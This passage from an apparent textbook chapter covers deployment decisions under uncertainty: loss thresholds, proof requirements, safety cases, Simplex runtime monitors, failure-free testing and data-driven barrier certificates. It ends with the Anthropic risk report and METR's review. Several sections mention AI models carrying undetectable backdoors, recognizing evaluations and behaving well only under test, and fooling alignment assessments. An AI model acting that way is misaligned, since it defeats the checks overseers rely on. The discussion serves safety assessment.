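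An unsafe system might never fail in service, so L should be the expected loss over the system's lifetime, not the loss from the worst accident. If an accident would cause a loss of 1,000B and an unsafe system has a 10% chance of causing one, L is about 100B.

The people who would suffer the loss are often not those who benefit. A manufacturer that counts only its own costs will set L too low, which is a reason to let a regulator set the threshold. This work is unfinished for advanced AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of parliament, puts defining harms and acceptable risks first in its list of ten gaps.

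### Making proof a condition of deployment

Some researchers would not leave the decision to an estimated probability. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings,
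- a safety specification, which states the acceptable effects,
- a verifier, which provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

A barrier certificate fits this scheme. The differential equation is the world model, the unsafe set gives the specification, and the sum-of-squares check is the verifier.

When nobody can find a proof of perfect safety, the proposal's definition also accepts a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation grows. A failed barrier search would rule out deployment under a rule that accepts only proofs, but not under this definition if the engineer could supply one of these other guarantees.

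Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also give a model a backdoor that is computationally infeasible to detect without knowing the trigger. A model might even behave well only when it recognizes a test. To show that theory helps, they point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspections probably explain part of that improvement.

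The British research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, funds related work in its Safeguarded AI programme. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said it had since stopped the selection process for one technical area and widened another beyond the control of physical systems to include software and hardware verification. ARIA is now building an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified artifacts. The programme's thesis, updated in May 2026, applies these tools to cybersecurity. The programme aims to make proofs easier to produce, which would make a proof requirement easier to meet, but it does not set a condition for deployment.

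### Weighing all the evidence

The alternative is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine certificates, tests, failed searches for unsafe behavior, operating experience and limits on how people use the system. A missing certificate weakens this argument but doesn't necessarily defeat it.

To compare the two positions, take the earlier 1,000 systems, of which 100 are unsafe. One rule deploys only certified systems. Another deploys every system in which a counterexample search with d = 0.8 finds nothing, which lets through all 900 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones. The total values are

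| Share of safe systems certified (c) | Loss L | Deploy only with a certificate | Deploy unless a counterexample turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4B | 810B | 820B |
| 0.05 | 4B | 45B | 820B |
| 0.9 | 100B | 810B | −1,100B |
| 0.05 | 100B | 45B | −1,100B |

When the loss is moderate, requiring a certificate gives up little of the benefit of deployment if the search certifies most safe systems, but almost all of it if the search certifies few. Requiring a certificate is better in both cases when the loss is large.

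An engineer who weighs the evidence can still reject a system that has no known counterexample. With L = 100B, the engineer would deploy only certified systems, just as if a proof were required, because every other system is at least 2.3% likely to be unsafe, which is above the 1% threshold. If the probabilities are right, weighing the evidence does at least as well on average as requiring a proof, because the evidence includes any proof.

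The best argument for requiring a certificate is therefore that the probabilities may be wrong. If d is really 0.2, the counterexample search misses 80 unsafe systems instead of 20. With L = 4B, deploying unless the search finds a counterexample is then worth 580B, less than the 810B from requiring a certificate when c = 0.9. Developers also have an incentive to overestimate d, because a high value makes a search that finds nothing look more reassuring.

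A safety case can miss failures on untested inputs. The networks with planted counterexamples withstood thousands of attack attempts, but a safety case based on those attempts would have been wrong. Supporters of safety cases can reply that a good one lists the untested conditions and either keeps the system out of them or adds a safeguard there. That works for conditions someone has thought of, but it helps less against a failure hidden among ordinary inputs.

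### Easy specifications and large models

Requiring a proof can also reward developers for choosing a property that is easy to prove. The vehicle in the previous section never touched the obstacle in simulation, but it typically passed within about a millimetre. A developer could meet a "no contact" specification with such a vehicle, even though no one would want it on a road.

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition is meant to prevent this. It requires the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, and the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. These conditions help only if someone other than the developer can reject an inadequate specification. A good specification is also much harder to write for a general-purpose system. Collision avoidance has a clear geometric definition, but whether a chatbot's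 advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the user and the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which answers the possible objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system meets the specification. With ε equal to one in a million, this bound is about 90% after 100,000 steps. Even a correct proof of that length would miss the 1% threshold, which allows only about 10,000 steps for this ε.

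They also argue that any AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be predicting the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a system might predict well without containing a model that people can inspect or a verifier can use. Their stronger reply is that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

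Proving properties of a large AI model itself may be infeasible. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a verifier can sometimes check the model's output instead, as with the barrier certificates that language models proposed. The same approach could cover programs or controller designs written by AI. It is much harder to apply to advice or open-ended actions, which rarely have a precise specification.

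### Operating only in the certified region

If the engineer can certify only part of the state space, the system can be restricted to that part. In the earlier cubic equation with an uncertain coefficient, the certified region is |x| < 0.816. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.05, the engineer should start the system only when the reading is below 0.766 in absolute value.

The guarantee covers every allowed start, however rare, but it depends on the model and the sensor's error bound. It doesn't apply to states outside the region, so the engineer needs another way to handle them. A vehicle might refuse to start or ask a human to take over.

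An image classifier can similarly act only on images for which a verifier proves the label stable. In one earlier experiment, layer-wise bounds proved this for 38% of test images, so people or another system would have had to handle the rest. The proof shows only that small changes to the image can't alter the label, which may still be wrong.

### Handing over to a verified controller

Runtime assurance lets you deploy a learned controller without a certificate for it. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller runs the system in normal conditions while a simple monitor tracks the state. The monitor switches control to a verified backup controller before the system leaves the region from which the backup can keep it safe.

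Suppose a vehicle approaches a fixed obstacle at speed v, and its brakes reduce its speed by 2 m/s every second. It needs v²/4 metres to stop. During braking, v²/4 falls at the rate v, as fast as the distance to the obstacle shrinks. The difference between v²/4 and the distance therefore stays constant, and it is a barrier certificate for the braking vehicle. The proof does not depend on the neural network that drives the vehicle the rest of the time.

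At 10 m/s, the vehicle needs 25 metres to stop, but the monitor must brake earlier than that because the vehicle can speed up between checks. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the network can accelerate the vehicle at up to 2 m/s², the vehicle could travel another 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 m/s before the next check. It would then need 26.01 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore brake if the obstacle is less than 27.02 metres away.

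The vehicle is guaranteed never to hit the obstacle, whatever the network does, as long as the monitor, the sensors and the brakes work as modelled. On a wet road where the brakes slow the vehicle at only 1.5 m/s², it needs more than 33 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. The proof also doesn't cover an obstacle that moves towards the vehicle.

A suitable backup doesn't always exist. A car can often stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a backup that can keep it flying or land it. Frequent handovers to the backup also reduce performance. The safety filter in the previous section interferes less because it changes individual commands, but it needs a barrier condition that some available command can always satisfy.

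### What failure-free tests can show

Engineers can also bound the failure rate by testing. If a system fails independently with probability q on each trial, it survives n trials with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. When a system has survived all n trials, setting this probability equal to 5% and solving for q gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, the bound is about 1 in 1,000.

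Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. The test supports this claim with only 63% confidence, and 95% confidence would take three million miles without an intervention. They also warn that other drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles after getting used to them. The test miles would then no longer represent the roads the vehicles drive on.

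It also matters that the test runs are independent, because a thousand runs on the same stretch of road may all fail to expose the same problem. If the network is retrained, earlier runs no longer count toward the total.

The required number of trials grows quickly when a failure would be serious or the system will be used heavily. For the chance of any failure in N future demands to stay below about 1%, q must be at most 0.01/N, and showing this takes 300N failure-free trials. Civil aviation aims to keep catastrophic failure conditions below about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate by testing would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft, so tests alone can't provide the evidence for targets this strict.

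### Certificates learned from data

Sometimes the engineer has recorded runs but no exact equations. For this case, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, train a neural network on sampled trajectories to act as a barrier certificate. Their condition lets the network's output rise along a trajectory, but too slowly to get from its highest value on the starting states to its lowest value on the unsafe states before a deadline T. They tighten the condition by a margin so that it also covers the times between recorded states. The margin depends on how fast the state and the network's gradient can change.

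In a jet engine model with two state variables, 1,000 sampled runs gave an average violation level of about 1.5% at 99% confidence. This means the sampling and training procedure has at least a 99% chance of producing a certificate that fails on at most that share of new runs. The guarantee applies only to runs whose starting states are drawn the same way as in the sample, and only up to the deadline. A run on which the certificate fails may still be safe.

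If all 1,000 runs were safe, counting them would bound the chance of an unsafe run at about 0.46%, with the same confidence. The certificate's bound is looser because training fitted the certificate to the same runs, and because its conditions are stricter than safety. The count is more useful if you only need to decide whether to deploy. But the certificate also assigns a value to every state, which could help in designing a controller. Rickard and colleagues are working towards this use.

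An earlier method produces a certificate that, at the same confidence, holds for every run, but it needed 257,149 pairs of states and about 14 times as much computing time as the new method. For a system with four variables, the earlier method would have needed at least 10¹⁹ samples. The new method used 100 runs on that system, but its violation level was 21%, which is too high for most safety-critical uses.

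*Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (Lefringhausen, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) deals with uncertainty about the system itself. The engineer knows which monomials appear in the equations but not their coefficients, and has only noisy measurements that may not reveal the full state. A Bayesian method combines a prior with these measurements to draw many plausible systems. The engineer uses a sum-of-squares program to find a single certificate for some of these systems, then tests it on the others.

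If the certificate is valid for all 300 independent test systems, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1%, with 95% confidence, on the probability that it is invalid for the true system. Unlike a bound on the share of bad runs, this bound is close to the probability p in the decision rule. But it assumes that the true system is a typical draw from the prior. If the real equations contain a term that the engineer left out, more samples from the wrong family won't reveal it.

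### Aviation and automotive guidance

Published guidance for learned components relies more on weighing evidence than on requiring proofs. A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets machine learning objectives for the data, the training process, the trained model's performance on new inputs and the conditions in which it may operate. Formal methods are one way to support some of these objectives. EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to explain a "black box" well enough, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as monitoring the output and switching to a conventional backup, as in the Simplex architecture. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

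The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates systems that finish learning before deployment from those that keep learning in service. This distinction matters for certificates because a proof about one set of network weights no longer applies when the weights change. The roadmap also favours introducing AI gradually, starting with uses where failure would do less harm.

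UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires an independent assessment and a safety case with evidence for its claims. It doesn't prescribe formal proof or any other single technique. Under the standard, developers also track indicators while the vehicles are in service that would reveal if a claim in the safety case is false. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, likewise calls for an argument supported by evidence.

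Under this guidance, a failed certificate search does not automatically disqualify a component, but the developer has to support the unproved property with other evidence or limit the harm if it is false.

### Weighing evidence about a large AI model

Assessments of large AI models rely even more on judgement. In its August 2026 risk report, the AI company Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. The case is relevant here only as an example of deciding without a proof. The theorems about infeasibility don't apply to it because there was no convex certificate search, and so no template, solver or dual solution.

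Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its argument from eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The report supports this claim with experience from earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, an analysis of the training process and an alignment assessment. It also lists reasons the argument might fail, including that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

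METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

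These judgements are compatible. No certificate search took place, so c is zero, and an assessment that finds nothing multiplies the odds of misalignment by 1 − d. If the assessment would detect 90% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers a 10% prior to 1.1%. If it would detect only 30%, the result lowers the prior only to 7.2%. METR (2026) had already raised this issue in March, when it disagreed with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. If a model recognizes a test and behaves well during it, d is smaller.

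Several assessments may also share this weakness. If the same models would fool all of them, further clean results add nothing to the first.

The argument from limited capabilities also doesn't carry over to a more capable successor. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe in this respect even if it is misaligned, but a more capable one may not be. In a separate review of the risks from automated AI research, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

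Outsiders can find such judgements hard to check, whereas anyone can check a published barrier certificate. The October review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to rely more on METR's judgement.

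### Reporting an inconclusive result

An inconclusive search is useful to others only if they know what the engineer tried. "Verification failed" could mean almost anything, and readers may take it to mean that the system is unsafe. A better report states the narrowest conclusion that the computation supports and records the details behind it. For the earlier search for a straight-line certificate, the conclusion would be "no polynomial of degree at most 1 satisfies these barrier conditions", and the record might look like this:

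| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Starting set, unsafe set and any deadline | Start in [−1, 1], never enter [1.5, 2], no deadline |
| Model | Equations, region, disturbances and where the model came from | x′ = −x on the whole line, no disturbances, textbook example |
| Template | Family of functions, exact conditions and form of the multipliers | Polynomials that never increase along the motion, with sum-of-squares multipliers |
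| Degree | Degrees of the function and the multipliers, including earlier attempts | Function of degree 1, constant multipliers, no earlier attempts |
| Solver status | Solver, version, tolerances, time limit and exact message | "Infeasible" after 0.1 seconds, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
| Dual check | Whether exact arithmetic confirms the dual solution, and whether it leads to a real run | Confirmed exactly; the simulation from x = 1 decays to zero, so the counterexample is spurious |
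| Falsification effort | Method, number and length of runs, how starting states were chosen, and closest approach | 1,000 evenly spaced starts including both ends, 10 units of time each, closest approach 0.5 |

If the engineer has measured c and d on similar systems, the report should include both values and a description of those systems. Someone with a different prior or a different loss L can then use the same result to make their own decision.
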